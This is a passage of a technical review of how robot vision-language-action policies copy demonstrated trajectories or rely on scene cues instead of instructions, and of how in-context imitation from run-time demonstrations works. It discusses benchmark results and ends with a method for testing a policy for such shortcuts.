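The other two policies failed differently. Being-H0.5 favoured the top object whatever the instruction, although the words had some effect. π0.5's scores for the colour words add up to 105, so those words seem to have made little difference to its choice. It also often stopped early. The paper suggests that the word and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out, but it doesn't test this.

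All the percentages are multiples of 5, so each is probably based on about 20 trials. The training also differed in that GR00T-N1.6's vision encoder and language model stayed frozen during fine-tuning, because updating them on this small dataset had degraded what they had already learned. Freezing them may have made it easier to learn a new response to a word than a new way of combining the word with the image.

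### Familiar orders and skipped steps

BeTTER also tests whether policies can combine known steps in a new sequence. In a fast-food task, the demonstrations showed a burger being added to the order, followed by either fries or a drink. In the test, the policy had to add fries and then a drink. Success rates are in per cent.

| Policy | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
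|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Being-H0.5 | 65 | 40 | 0 |

The policies tended to start with the burger, as every demonstration had. In this case the opening scene and habit influenced them more than the instruction did. The test does require some new movement, however, because the robot had never fetched fries first and had to begin a known step from an unfamiliar starting point.

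The demonstrations began with two burgers on the table. After the robot packed one, one was left and the next step was to pack the fries. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went straight to the fries. They treated the number of burgers as a sign of progress through the task, which is a shortcut based on the scene.

The paper also describes this kind of test on a real arm, using a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations. When told to put all the fruit in a basket, the robot packed the lemon and then grasped at the empty place where a mangosteen had stood in training. When the lemon started in the basket and the mangosteen was on the table, the robot sometimes froze. The paper gives no success rates for these tests. The tablecloth was green for this instruction and blue for a shorter task with only the lemon, so the policy could also have identified the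 task from the cloth.

These policies still respond to some features of the scene. On the real arm, the shorter task ended correctly when the lemon was already in the basket. In simulation, when a red block replaced a red apple, π0.5 left the block alone in 85 per cent of trials.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes the failures to a loss of understanding when engineers turn a vision-language model into a fast robot controller. Its evidence comes from question-answering tests on a separate 2-billion-parameter model, whose score for locating objects and places fell from 29.5 to 7.5 when it received a single 224-by-224-pixel image instead of several sharper ones. Such a loss could contribute to the failures, but the paper didn't measure it in the three policies it tested. A policy could also locate the right object and still not reach for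 it.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Zhang and colleagues investigated whether VLA models lose the ability to find a named object or fail to act on it. In the five Object scenes from their new-request test, they also kept the original request but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the six models first closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 rollouts, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, first closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 rollouts and on the moved object in 42.

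As in the swap test by Chen and colleagues, either the scene or the instruction could have led the arm to the old place. The test with new requests separates these two explanations. In 197 of 200 rollouts, π0 went to the place where the requested object had stood in the demonstrations for that object, as did π0-FAST in 191 and π0.5 in 157. The object was now elsewhere, and of these three models only π0.5 ever closed on it, in two rollouts. For these models, the instruction selects a place rather than an object, which supports Chen and colleagues' account of π0.5.

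To check whether the models had located the object, Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much one token draws on another. They moved nine objects and measured how strongly the tokens of each object's name attended to the part of the image that showed it. This attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, and between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average in OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5's figure dropped to 1.3, so the attention depended on the name.

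The difference arose before fine-tuning on LIBERO. PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying all three π models, attends to the moved object, and so does π0.5 after general robot training alone. π0 and π0-FAST at the same stage do not. π0.5's pretraining included web images and questions about them, which may have preserved the ability, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

Attention to the right object doesn't prove that the policy uses it. The instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens indirectly, through image tokens that attend to the instruction, or directly, when the action tokens attend to it themselves. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, leaving the images and instruction unchanged. The table shows the results for π0.5 in 200 rollouts with swapped objects.

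| Blocked route | First closed on the requested object | First closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column leaves out two tasks in which the swap put the requested object at the suite's other usual target position, because a policy using a shortcut could also reach there. The last column includes them, so completed tasks can outnumber the reaches in the first column.

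Blocking the route through the image eliminated every counted reach for the moved object, so π0.5 already uses the object's location. But the instruction's direct influence often outweighs it: blocking that direct route more than doubled the reaches for the moved object and roughly halved the returns to the old place. Zhang and colleagues call this "Seeing Is Not Reaching".

In the original scenes, π0.5 still closed on the right object in 199 of 200 rollouts when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary training does little to favor the one that depends on the object's position.

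Zhang and colleagues also tested the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens in a task with orange juice. They gave the action tokens the instruction for a second object while the image tokens still received the original instruction. The gripper first closed at the second object's usual place in 16 of 50 rollouts, but never did so when the action tokens received the original instruction or none. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper first closed there in all 50 rollouts if the action tokens received the second object's instruction, compared with 30 if they received none.

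The object's name matters mainly on the route through the image. Blocking only the name there still reduced the reaches from 29 to 0, while blocking only the name on the direct route left them at 30. The other words evidently carry the information behind the shortcut too. By the time the action tokens attend to the instruction, its words have exchanged information with one another and with the image, so the two routes aren't fully independent.

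The explanation doesn't apply to π0. With its direct route blocked, π0 returned to the old place in 198 of 200 rollouts, compared with 197 before. With the route through the image blocked, its gripper first closed at the suite's other usual target position in 72 rollouts. So π0's image tokens seem to carry information about which familiar place to visit, but not about which object is there. A return to the old place can mean that a policy no longer connects the name with the object, or that it still does but something else has more influence.

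Both can happen in one model. π0.5's attention didn't single out the barbecue sauce by name, and in 50 rollouts with the sauce's position swapped, the policy never reached for it first. All the experiments used LIBERO scenes and one simulated arm, and Zhang and colleagues blocked the routes in only two of the six models.

### How far the object moves

These results also help explain why π0.5 can follow a target over a distance of 10 centimetres but still miss one across the tabletop. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in Goal scenes and left their usual places empty. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the gripper first closed on the object.

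| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

π0 and π0-FAST reached some nearby objects although their attention didn't reliably connect the name with the moved object. A policy can therefore correct its aim towards something close to the familiar place without identifying it by name. This fits the swap-and-shift test, in which the wrong object was also only 10 centimetres from the usual spot.

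In π0.5, the action tokens attended less to the requested object when the gripper was farther from it, especially in the wrist-camera image, while attention from the object's name to the object remained high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback at close range may refine a movement that the instruction has already directed to the wrong place.

### When the scene or the instruction dominates

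The training data determine which shortcuts are possible. In the Goal suite, a policy has to use the instruction, and it sometimes switches to another demonstrated task by mistake. In the Object suite, either cue is enough, and models differ in which one they follow. In the five-scene test, only the π models mostly followed the instruction.

Success rates can hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested new requests across three suites of LIBERO-PRO. The next table shows how often, in per cent, the requested object was the first one each policy closed its gripper on, or the first it touched if the task needed no grasp.

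| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 31 | 21 |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 23 | 11 |
| π0-FAST | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| π0 | 10 | 33 | 56 |
| π0.5 | 13 | 65 | 55 |

On Object, none of the six policies reaches the requested object in more than 13 per cent of rollouts. Some go to the scene's usual target, and others go to a place associated with the request. On Spatial, the π models do much better than the rest. However, many of the new Spatial requests describe a bowl in a place that appears in another task's demonstrations, such as on the stove. A policy can reach the right bowl by going to the place it associates with those words, so the higher scores don't prove that the π models searched the scene for it.

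The wording of the test can also change how much the instruction matters relative to the scene. In the five-scene test, π0.5 followed the instruction about four times as often as the scene, although Fang and colleagues had attributed its errors on new requests to vision overriding language. The scene may well have mattered more on Spatial, where Chen and colleagues named a new destination and π0.5 always kept to the original one.

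It remains unclear why models respond differently to the same demonstrations. Training on one suite at a time might encourage a policy to rely on the scene, and the OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA policies in the five-scene comparison were trained only on the Object suite. But Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT still followed the scene on Object after training on all four suites together. The models also differ in architecture, pretraining and underlying vision-language model, and the six-model comparison doesn't separate these factors.

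## Copying a demonstration shown at run time

An instruction-following policy draws on motions from its training data. With in-context imitation, the user shows the robot a demonstration at run time, and the policy takes it as an extra input, with no change to its weights. The demonstration can be a robot recording with images and actions, or a video of a person's hands. It gives the policy another motion to copy, which may be wrong for the scene in front of the robot.

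*JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to one-shot imitation learning, which Yan Duan and colleagues described in 2017. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* presents a later system, ICRT, which treats images, arm positions and actions as one long sequence, so a demonstration at the start acts as a prompt, much like an example given to a language model.

Training usually takes two recordings of the same task. The policy receives one as its prompt, $C$, and learns to predict the actions in the other:

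$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\log\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,C)$$

This is still behaviour cloning, and the loss still measures only agreement with a recording.

### Recognition, mimicry and transfer

Suppose the video shows a hand moving left to pick up a red block, but in the robot's scene the red block is on the right. In the training recordings of this task, the block always stood in the middle of the table. A policy could respond in three ways:

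| Behaviour | What the policy takes from the video | Where the arm goes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Which familiar task this is; it then runs the usual motion | The middle |
| Mimicry | The path of the hand | Left |
| Transfer | What the hand was reaching for; it then finds that object in the current scene | Right |

Recognition is the lookup described earlier, except that the key is a video instead of an instruction. In mimicry, the policy copies the trajectory in the prompt, so it doesn't need a stored one. Only transfer reaches the block in this example. Recognition would also have reached it if the block had been on the right in training, so a test can separate all three behaviours only if the block is in a different place in training, in the prompt and in the test.

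Transfer also requires inferring the purpose of the demonstration. The same video fits "fetch the red block", "fetch the nearest block" and "clear the left side of the table". *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, notes that someone must specify whether the object's identity matters or another object may play the same role. Sometimes the path is part of the task, as when a robot must draw strokes in a particular order, which the finished drawing does not show.

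### When training rewards mimicry

If the robot's surroundings match those in the demonstration, one-shot imitation reduces to finding the corresponding moment and replaying the actions, as *Learning Generalizable Imitator Policy for Runtime Imitation from a Single Demonstration* notes. The same is true of the pairs used in training. Let $x_v$ be the block's position in the video and $x_s$ its position in the robot's scene, and consider policies that aim for

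$$\hat{x}=w\,x_s+(1-w)\,x_v$$

With $w=1$ the policy transfers, and with $w=0$ it mimics. The extra squared error is $(1-w)^2(x_s-x_v)^2$, which is zero for every $w$ if both recordings in a pair share a layout. If the block is independently 20 centimetres left or right of centre in each recording, half of the pairs disagree by 40 centimetres. The average extra error is then $800(1-w)^2$, so training favours transfer.

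*In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (2026) reports an example of this. When the policy was trained on robot recordings that were each paired with a human video of nearly the same layout, it moved to where the object had been in the video. When the pairs combined recordings from different groups, it moved to the object's current position. Both versions received human videos as prompts, so the difference came from the pairing.

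*The Imitator Game* (2026) is a benchmark that varies the mismatch between video and scene across four levels. According to *RoboDemo* (2026), the scene is identical to the video at L0, and the later levels change the objects' positions (L1), their appearance (L2) and how they can serve the purpose (L3). The red block is an example of L1. At L0, the policy is supposed to reproduce the demonstrated trajectory, so it can score high by pure mimicry.

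Results on "unseen" tasks also need care, because the policy may have been trained on those tasks before the test. *JEPA-ICL* (2026), for example, fine-tunes its policy on ten robot demonstrations of each unseen task before testing it on this benchmark. The policy could then reproduce motions learned in fine-tuning instead of taking them from the video.

### Swapping the goal and the order

Liang and colleagues measured how much a policy takes from its prompt, using two paired tests that a recent survey of the field had recommended. Each test compares demonstrations that differ in one respect.

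One test changes the goal. The policy works in LIBERO's shared Goal scene without an instruction and receives a demonstration of a goal other than its default. The context-following rate is the share of rollouts that achieve the demonstrated goal. The other test keeps the final state the same but varies the order of the steps. The policy has to put two objects into a container, and the demonstration shows which one goes in first. The instruction does not specify the order. The order-match rate is the share of rollouts that follow the demonstrated order.

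The table compares two versions of one policy on goals and object pairs absent from training, with results in per cent. Both versions compress each demonstration into eight vectors, called slots, so that many demonstrations fit into the input. The action-only version trains the slots using only the loss on predicted actions, while JEDI adds other training terms.

| | Action-only | JEDI |
|---|---|---|
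| Context-following rate | 34.1 | 74.9 |
| Order-match rate | 52.2 | 84.1 |

With neither an instruction nor a demonstration, π0 achieved 9.1 per cent of the same goals, so even the action-only version made some use of the prompt. Its order-match rate needs a different baseline, because a policy that ignored the demonstrated order but always put both objects away would score about 50 per cent if both orders were equally common.

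Success rates can hide this difference. On the Spatial suite without instructions, the action-only version succeeded in 84.6 per cent of rollouts with one demonstration and JEDI in 80.3 per cent. π0 succeeded in 52.8 per cent there without any demonstration, so less of either rate can be attributed to the prompt.

Neither paired test distinguishes mimicry from transfer. Object positions in the Goal scene vary by only a few centimetres between runs, so a policy that repeated the demonstrated path with small visual corrections would usually achieve the demonstrated goal. It would also put the objects away in the demonstrated order. The context-following rate therefore measures how much the prompt controls the robot. Testing whether the policy inferred the task from the prompt requires moving the objects as well as changing the prompt, as in the red-block case.

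In a different experiment, on three LIBERO suites, Liang and colleagues varied the layouts more widely. With eight randomly chosen demonstrations, JEDI's success fell from 80.2 per cent on standard layouts to 55.1 per cent on the varied ones. It recovered to 74.0 per cent when the system chose demonstrations that had predicted other demonstrations well in layouts like the current one. The policy evidently benefits from prompts that suit the scene, though varied layouts also make the tasks themselves harder.

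### How JEDI trains its slots

JEDI trains the slots by having a small network use them, along with the current observation, to predict the next keyframe in the robot's own episode. A keyframe is a moment when the gripper opens or closes, the arm almost stops, or the episode ends. The network predicts the features that a fixed, pretrained video model assigns to that keyframe, without having to generate an image.

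Much of the next keyframe is predictable from the current image alone, so the network can do well while ignoring the demonstration. A counterfactual term penalises this. Let $\mathrm{err}(C)$ be the prediction error with the correct demonstrations and $\mathrm{err}(C')$ the error after replacing them with wrong ones. For a set $\mathcal N$ of replacements, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{cf}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{C'\in\mathcal N}\max\big(0,\;m+\mathrm{err}(C)-\mathrm{err}(C')\big)$$

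The margin $m$ is 0.1. If the error is 0.30 with the right demonstration and 0.35 with a wrong one, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero once the error with the wrong demonstration reaches 0.40.

A task negative is a demonstration of a different task in the same scene. Using it pushes the slots to encode the target and the goal. A process negative shows the same task done differently, for example with the objects in the opposite order or with a higher grasp. Liang and colleagues call the ratio $\mathrm{err}(C')/\mathrm{err}(C)$ demonstration dependence. A value near 1 means the prediction barely depends on which demonstration the network receives.

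The next table shows results as the terms are added one at a time. Success is measured with eight demonstrations and an instruction, and averaged over three LIBERO suites. The first three columns are percentages.

| Training of the slots | Success | Context-following | Order match | Dependence, task | Dependence, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action loss only | 64.2 | 34.1 | 52.2 | – | – |
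| With keyframe prediction | 78.1 | 46.3 | 56.2 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| With prediction and task negatives | 76.6 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
| With prediction and both negatives (JEDI) | 80.2 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 2.21 | 1.49 |
| JEDI, slots trained first and then frozen | 75.4 | 59.5 | 71.5 | 2.82 | 1.76 |

Prediction alone raises success by 14 points but leaves the dependence close to 1, so most of the gain probably doesn't come from closer attention to the demonstration. Task negatives greatly improve goal following but hardly affect the order, which improves only with process negatives.

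Process negatives require labels that mark which demonstrations differ, and those labels alone might have produced the improvement. To test this, Liang and colleagues gave the same labels to a method that pulls the slots of matching demonstrations together and pushes the others apart, without predicting anything. Its order-match rate was 73.5 per cent, so the labels account for much of the improvement, though not all of it.

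The frozen version has the highest demonstration dependence values in the table but follows the prompt less often than ordinary JEDI, so a higher value does not always mean better prompt following. The ratio describes the network that predicts keyframes, and the policy that moves the arm may use the same slots differently.

JEDI also depends on leaving out the instruction in half of the training examples. When the instruction was always present, success with eight demonstrations stayed at 78.2 per cent, but the context-following rate dropped from 74.9 to 45.1 per cent. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found that leaving out instructions made π0.5 follow new requests less often. Both results make sense if a policy learns to rely on whatever inputs remain, which were the scene for π0.5 and include the demonstration for JEDI.

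Adding demonstrations of the same goal did not strengthen that goal's influence. With 16 demonstrations instead of one, JEDI's success rate on the demonstrated Goal tasks without instructions fell from 74.9 to 61.2 per cent, and the action-only version's fell from 34.1 to 20.8 per cent.

### When the instruction contradicts the demonstration

Liang and colleagues then stated the order in the instruction, with words such as "before" and "not until". Some prompts showed the same order and others the opposite. They counted a rollout as successful if it followed the instruction. The table gives successes out of 80, with the standard wording and paraphrases combined.

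| Policy | Demonstrations agree | Demonstrations show the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI | 57 | 63 |
| Action-only | 54 | 36 |

Given the instruction but no demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 46 of 80 trials. JEDI did better even with demonstrations in the wrong order, perhaps because they still show how to grasp and place the objects. The action-only version succeeded less often when the demonstrations contradicted the instruction, although it had hardly followed the demonstrated order when the instruction did not specify one. The test covers only two pairs of objects.

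On a real two-armed robot, JEDI followed the instruction in 6 of 10 conflicts when given one video of a person's hands, and in 8 of 10 when given eight. The action-only version did so in 4 of 10 with one video. Ten conflicts per condition are too few to rank the methods firmly.

The designer decides whether the demonstration or the instruction should take priority when they conflict. Someone who demonstrates a fold because it is hard to describe may want the video to override a loosely worded request. Liang and colleagues also warn that a policy that follows its demonstrations closely will follow harmful or mistaken ones.

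### Variety of tasks in training

A policy trained on only a few tasks can treat the prompt as a label for one of them. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues studied this with drawing and laundry tasks in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026).

The drawing experiments used up to 2,000 generated drawings, with five demonstrations of each. At test time, the policy received one human demonstration of a new drawing and had to reproduce the drawing on a board turned to a different angle. The task was to copy the strokes relative to the board, so repeating the recorded movements exactly would have put the lines in the wrong place. The policy's error was 80.7 per cent lower than that of a policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing.

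With the total number of demonstrations fixed, training on more drawings with fewer demonstrations of each worked better. Error on new drawings kept falling until there were about 1,000 training tasks. In simulated tabletop tasks with a limited set of objects and actions, a few hundred training tasks were enough for the prompt to help.

The laundry experiment had only three tasks, all starting from the same flat sweater: fold the left sleeve, fold the right sleeve, or fold the bottom up. The table shows the number of successes in 25 rollouts per task for policies that received the task either in words or as a new demonstration.

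| Task | Words | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 24 | 19 |
| Right sleeve | 25 | 25 |
| Bottom up | 25 | 15 |

In 12 of the 16 failures with a demonstration, the robot competently carried out all or part of a different fold. In four of them, the right arm took hold of the bottom as demonstrated, but the left arm folded the sleeve. The robot seems to have mistaken the demonstrated task for another one. Patel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations identified the task less reliably than three distinct phrases because they varied in length and sweater position.

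They also found that the drawing policy's attention moved through the demonstration in the prompt as the drawing progressed. When they restored the canvas to an earlier state, the attention jumped back to the matching part of the demonstration and continued from there. The policy thus works partly like the lookup table built by He and colleagues, except that it searches the prompt and adapts what it finds to the angle of the board. Attention alone doesn't prove that these parts of the demonstration determined the policy's actions, but the drawings became less accurate when the prompt contained no actions or less than one image per second.

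Wang, Qian and Johns (2026), in *Instant-Fold*, found a similar effect of variety in simulated clothes folding. They varied how the robot folds the sleeves and body and in which order, and tested ways of folding that were absent from training. A rollout succeeded only if it followed the demonstrated way and folded accurately. As the number of ways in training rose from 4 to 8 to 16, success on new ones rose from 38.7 to 58.3 to 63.7 per cent, while success on familiar ones rose only from 63.6 to 70.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues generated about 4,000 trajectories for each way of folding, so the larger sets probably contained more data as well as more variety. Patel and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of demonstrations fixed.

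Wang and colleagues also measured separately how often a policy chose the right way to fold and how often it folded successfully. After training on eight ways of folding, a policy given a verbal description of a new way chose it correctly in 92.0 per cent of rollouts, compared with 95.8 per cent for a policy given a demonstration. Their success rates differed much more, at 28.7 and 58.3 per cent respectively. The demonstration therefore helped mainly with carrying out the fold.

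### One motion, several possible goals

When several objects are within reach, the same movement can fit several goals. In *ICLR* (short for in-context imitation learning with visual reasoning), Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the intention clearer by adding a simple sketch to the prompt. At each moment, the sketch marks five points in the camera image along the gripper's remaining path. The policy learns to predict such a path for its own scene before predicting actions.

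They tested it on 18 LIBERO tasks that were absent from training. Each scene allowed more than one task, so the scene alone did not identify the right one. The objects were also in different places from those in the prompt, so copying the movement exactly was not enough. The table shows the average success rate (%) over four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Sketches its own path | Skips the sketch at run time |
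|---|---|---|
| ICRT, without sketches | – | 16.3 |
| Sketches in training, none in the prompt | 27.2 | 30.4 |
| Sketches in training and in the prompt | 33.3 | 54.1 |

Sketches in the prompt clearly helped, but the policy did best when it did not sketch its own path while acting. Nguyen and colleagues had trained it to cope with missing sketches because predicted ones can be wrong. The sketches show where the gripper went but not why, so a better score doesn't show that the policy inferred the goal. But a path that passes over one object and stops at another does rule out some possible goals.

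### Learning from videos of people

*Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboReel, a benchmark that pairs 2,000 videos of people with a simulated copy of the same tabletop. One method turns the video into a written instruction for π0.5, and another feeds frames of the video to π0.5 directly. The policies that received frames succeeded in about 50 per cent of trials, averaged over the ten tasks, while the policy that received written instructions succeeded in 19 per cent. With irrelevant objects on the table in both training and testing, the averages were about 44 and 16 per cent.

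The video therefore contained information that the written instruction lost or that the conversion got wrong. All ten tasks also appear in training, so a policy could recognise the task and then run its usual motion. Gu and colleagues restricted the benchmark to tasks with a checkable end state, so it can't show whether a policy follows a demonstrated order or style.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026, describes a commercial model that takes a video as its prompt and has carried out unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes. The company tested how far the robot's scene could differ from the video:

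| Level | Difference between video and scene |
|---|---|
| L1 | None |
| L2 | Objects shifted by 15 cm and turned by 30° |
| L3 | Objects shifted by 30 cm and turned by 45° |
| L4 | Different objects with the same use, at heights that differ by about 15 cm |
| L5 | Half of the actions need the opposite arm |

S1's success fell substantially only at L5. A robot that repeated the hand's path would miss an object 30 centimetres away, so the result at L3 is evidence against simple mimicry. It doesn't rule out recognition of a familiar task, because Skild AI does not state whether the task in this test was new to the model. The purpose is still the same at L5, so the drop there suggests that S1 bases its plan partly on how the demonstrator moved.

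Skild AI also used the same data to train a version that received language prompts. With 100,000 hours of training data, the version with video prompts completed 66 per cent of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, and the language version completed 9 per cent. People stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. S1 clearly uses the video, but some of these tasks may have needed little transfer. For the plant-potting task, the robot started work 11 minutes after the team began recording the video, in a scene they had already set up, so the layout had probably changed little. With only 1,000 hours of data, the language version did better on familiar tasks, at 53 per cent compared with 43 per cent for the video version. This agrees with the laundry experiment, in which words also worked better when there was little variety.

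Individual examples are better evidence of transfer, though they come without success rates. In one, the demonstrator watered a plant with a watering can, and S1 used a cup because no can was available. In another, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early, and S1 did the same step without making a mess.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a related ability in a model that had no special training for it. With one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its input, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip. The company chose the tasks without regard to what the pretraining data contained, so some may have been familiar. The company describes this rapid adaptation as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows", which would mean that the result depends largely on the model recognising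 the task.

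## How to test a policy for trajectory copying

Most of the experiments so far compare a policy's behaviour with the behaviour each possible shortcut would produce. An engineer can test a single policy the same way, as an invented task with two cups illustrates.

### List the cues that identified the task

Suppose the engineer has fine-tuned a VLA policy on 100 demonstrations, half with the instruction "pick up the red cup" and half with "pick up the blue cup". The cups differ only in colour. The red cup always stood on the left and the blue cup on the right. The engineer recorded the red-cup demonstrations on one day, with a white mat on the table, and the blue-cup demonstrations on another day, with a green mat. Under these conditions the policy succeeds in 95 per cent of trials.

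The instruction and the mat each identify the task, and so would any difference in lighting or camera angle between the two days. To look for cues that nobody noticed, the engineer can blank out both cups in the first image of each demonstration and train a small classifier to predict the task from the rest of the image. If the classifier beats chance on held-out demonstrations, the background contains a cue that the policy could use.

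At least four rules fit all the demonstrations:

- **Named cup:** go to the cup that the instruction names.
- **Instruction to place:** go left for "red" and right for "blue".
- **Mat to place:** go left on the white mat and right on the green one.
- **Mat to cup:** go to the red cup on the white mat and to the blue cup on the green one.

### Break one link at a time

Each test starts from the red-cup conditions and changes one thing. The last four columns show where each rule would send the arm.

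| Test | What changes | Named cup | Instruction to place | Mat to place | Mat to cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Rewording | The request is for "the crimson mug" | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Swap | The red cup is on the right, the blue cup on the left | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| New request | The request is for the blue cup | Right | Right | Left | Left |
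| New mat | The mat is green | Left | Left | Right | Right |

The rewording can't distinguish the rules, but the swap and the new request together can, because each rule produces a different pair of results. The engineer can then use the new mat to check the explanation. If the arm goes left in all five tests, some other feature of the scene, such as the lighting, may determine where it goes. The engineer should also run the mirror-image tests, starting from the blue-cup task, to reveal any general tendency to go left.

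The swap puts the red cup where the blue cup used to stand, so a policy could reach the red cup by going to the blue cup's old position by mistake. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left such reaches out of their comparison of blocked routes. A variant avoids this by putting the blue cup on the left and the red cup at the front of the table, where neither cup stood in training.

Even the original test needs some variation in position. CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which policies carry out chains of five instructions. Blocks can start anywhere within a range during training, but they always start in the same places in the standard test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, drew new positions from the training range, and the average number of instructions that X-VLA completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14. An engineer who tests only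 one layout might blame the swap for a failure that any small change of position would have caused.

The engineer should write down predictions before running any trials. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, Wang (2026) fixed the hypothesis, measure and statistical correction for each "declared" test in advance. Wang also chose settings on one group of starting states, confirmed the results on new ones, and reported the predictions that failed.

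### Controls

A failed swap means little if the robot could not have picked up the cup in its new place. That is unlikely here, because the cups have the same shape and the blue-cup demonstrations contain a grasp on the right. BeTTER relies on the same principle. Where the demonstrations don't cover the motion, a scripted program can show that the task is possible, as it did for Chen and colleagues. Replaying a recording adapted to the changed conditions can also show this. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that alters the robot's set-up, does this for changes such as a rotated frame of reference for the actions. The adapted replays had 93 to 107 per cent of the success rate of ordinary replays, so the altered tasks remained feasible.

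The policy's images must also show which choice is correct. Jiang and colleagues changed a block-stacking task in SimplerEnv so that the target block stood on another block instead of on the table. Success fell sharply for two of the strongest policies. But the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policies may have had to assume that every block was on the table. In the cup task, a person who sees only the policy's images, at the same resolution, should be able to point to the red cup in every test.

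Finally, the altered instruction has to reach the model. Logging the text at the model's input would have exposed LIBERO-PRO's loader fault. Testers can also run the policy on one recorded observation with the old and the new instruction, using the same starting noise, so that any difference in the predicted actions comes from the words.

An instruction can influence a policy without determining the outcome. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) describes a policy facing two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. In the first observation, changing the instruction redirected the 16 sampled action chunks from one bowl to the other. But after the instruction was switched, the policy still put the stove bowl on the plate, even though the new words continued to change its attention to the image. Testing therefore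 requires comparing predictions at several moments and watching complete rollouts.

### Baselines that cannot see or read

An open-loop replay sends the actions of one demonstration to the arm and ignores the cameras. In the cup task, a replayed red-cup demonstration should pass the original, rewording and new-mat tests, provided the cup is close to its recorded position. It should fail the swap and new-request tests. If it passes either, the test or its success condition is faulty. If the replay succeeds in 80 per cent of the original trials, the policy's 95 per cent success rate is weak evidence that the policy uses the cameras to locate the cup.

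Published baselines show how often a policy can succeed on LIBERO without images or without text instructions. *LIBERO-RIG* replayed two demonstrations of each task, presumably from their recorded starting states. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy of about 90 million parameters that receives images and a task number but no text. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Suite | Open-loop replay | Policy that cannot read |
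|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85 | 99.0 |
| Object | 90 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 85 | 98.8 |
| Long | 70 | 92.4 |

With only 20 replays per suite, each replay changes the rate by 5 points. Jiang and colleagues tuned their policy separately for each suite and report its best checkpoint. The policy came within a point of the best published imitation-learning result on three of the suites. On RoboCasa, a similar policy scored 18.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for the best published result. A capable policy would also score well on LIBERO, so Jiang and colleagues conclude only that a high score there is not evidence of general ability.

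Plain replay did much worse in *MILES* (2024), succeeding in 0 to 5 per cent of trials on five tasks from RLBench, another simulated benchmark. When the system first estimated the object's pose and moved the gripper to the matching starting point, replay succeeded in 65 to 95 per cent. *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (2023) likewise found that replaying one demonstration compares well with a learned policy once the gripper is aligned with the object. A grasp that resembles a demonstration is therefore no sign of a fault if the arm is at the right cup, so the test should focus on which cup the arm approaches.

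A failed replay doesn't prove that a task requires vision either. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, replayed 4,112 simulated demonstrations from their recorded starting states, and 78 per cent succeeded. The rate was 98 per cent for opening and closing things but 65 per cent for insertion and assembly. Tasks with more contact had lower rates, probably because tiny differences in state affect them more.

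A policy that does nothing is also worth running as a baseline. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of the 200 test scenarios counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted, so an idle policy would have scored 2.5 per cent.

### Record what the arm approached

A policy succeeds only if it chooses the right cup and lifts it, so a low success rate doesn't show which step failed. Zhang and colleagues measure the choice separately by recording which object is nearest the gripper when its command first changes from open to closed. SmolVLA completed no tasks in LIBERO-PRO's swapped Spatial or swapped Object scenes. It first closed on the requested object in 88.8 per cent of the Spatial episodes but in none of the Object episodes, so only the Object result looks like copying.

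Some altered tasks may be too hard for every available policy. Zhang and colleagues found that no policy ever succeeded on six of the 20 swapped Goal and Spatial tasks. On five of those six, π0.5 reached the target in 60 to 100 per cent of episodes.

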